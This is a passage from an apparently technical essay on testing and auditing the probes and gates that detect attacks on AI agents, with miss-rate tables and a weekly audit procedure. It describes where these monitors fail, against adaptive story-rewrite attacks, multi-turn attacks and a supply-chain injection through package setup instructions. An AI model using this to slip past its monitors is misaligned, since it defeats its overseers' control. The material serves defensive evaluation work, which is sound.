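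All three studies labelled whether an attack was present, so they don't measure how well a breach probe works. But a breach probe can learn similar shortcuts. For example, if attacks near the end of a long document succeed more often, the probe may learn the position instead of the attack. An auditor can check for this by comparing breaches with resisted attacks that have the same template, position and length. A simple classifier trained on those three features also provides a baseline for judging the probe, as the template did for BASIS.

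### Testing under conditions that training left out

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build these changes into a release test. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using different sources of data to train the probes, choose the thresholds and test the result. The test included very long prompts, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks.

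The evaluation also included adaptive attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. A separate check kept only the rewritten requests that drew a harmful answer. The adaptive results are therefore the closest to a measure of breach recall, even though the probes detect harmful requests and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The table compares an ordinary attention probe, the probe that the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

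| Test | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

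A test with only short prompts would have shown little difference between the two probes. The ordinary probe failed on long prompts because it averages over the whole text, which can hide a short harmful request. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well without training on any, but it was hardly better than the ordinary probe against adaptive attacks.

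Testing only on known jailbreaks would have given a false sense of security, since the selected probe missed about 18 times as many adaptive attacks as known jailbreaks. The adaptive attacks weren't especially sophisticated. Kramár and colleagues first tried repeatedly improving each attack using feedback, but this did little better than a single rewrite.

The overall score gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting may suit a service with a huge number of harmless users, but an operator protecting a payment tool would probably choose a different probe based on the same results.

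### An audit procedure

The tests before each release should include the attack families held out during calibration, matched harmless inputs, long documents, multi-turn tasks, and an attacker who can see the gate's decisions and try again. The operator should compare the old and new versions case by case, because a better total can hide new failures. When Apollo Research retested the strengthened auto mode, for example, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught.

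Each week, the operator can draw two random samples, one of refused attacks to replay and one of attacks that the defence recognised but let through. Tasks that could cause serious damage need larger samples. Each breach should get a severity score as well as a label. Anthropic scored Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm for either mode, and users of the two modes may do different work.

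The operator should decide in advance what result will make the gate go back to blocking every detected attack. An excess of breaches over the expected number, the sign that a gate needs recalibrating, can serve here too. With 300 passed attacks checked each week and an expected breach rate of 1%, a trigger set at eight breaches would go off by chance in about 1% of weeks, but in about nine weeks out of ten if the true rate rose to 4%. Other events should trigger the change immediately:

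- a single breach that causes serious damage;
- a change to the model, system prompt or tools that nobody has tested;
- a published attack that works against the gate;
- a failure in logging or replay that leaves the operator without current evidence.

Blocking on detection brings back the denial-of-service problem, so the operator should limit it to the affected task, tool or source where possible. Blocking also doesn't help against attacks the detector misses, which require narrower tool permissions or a pause in the service. Asking users to approve every action is a poor substitute. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

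Finally, people outside the company should test the gate with attacks that its developers have never seen, as Apollo Research did for auto mode. Outside testers can think of cases that the developers overlooked. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the auto mode result and suggested a case in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a second package that steals data. Following setup instructions is normal work for an agent, so a gate may have little reason to block the command.

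Outside testers should see the gate's decisions and have enough time to adapt their attacks to them. Their report should give the number of separate scenarios, the result for each one, and the attack success rate with the gate turned off, so readers can distinguish the gate's contribution from the model's own resistance.
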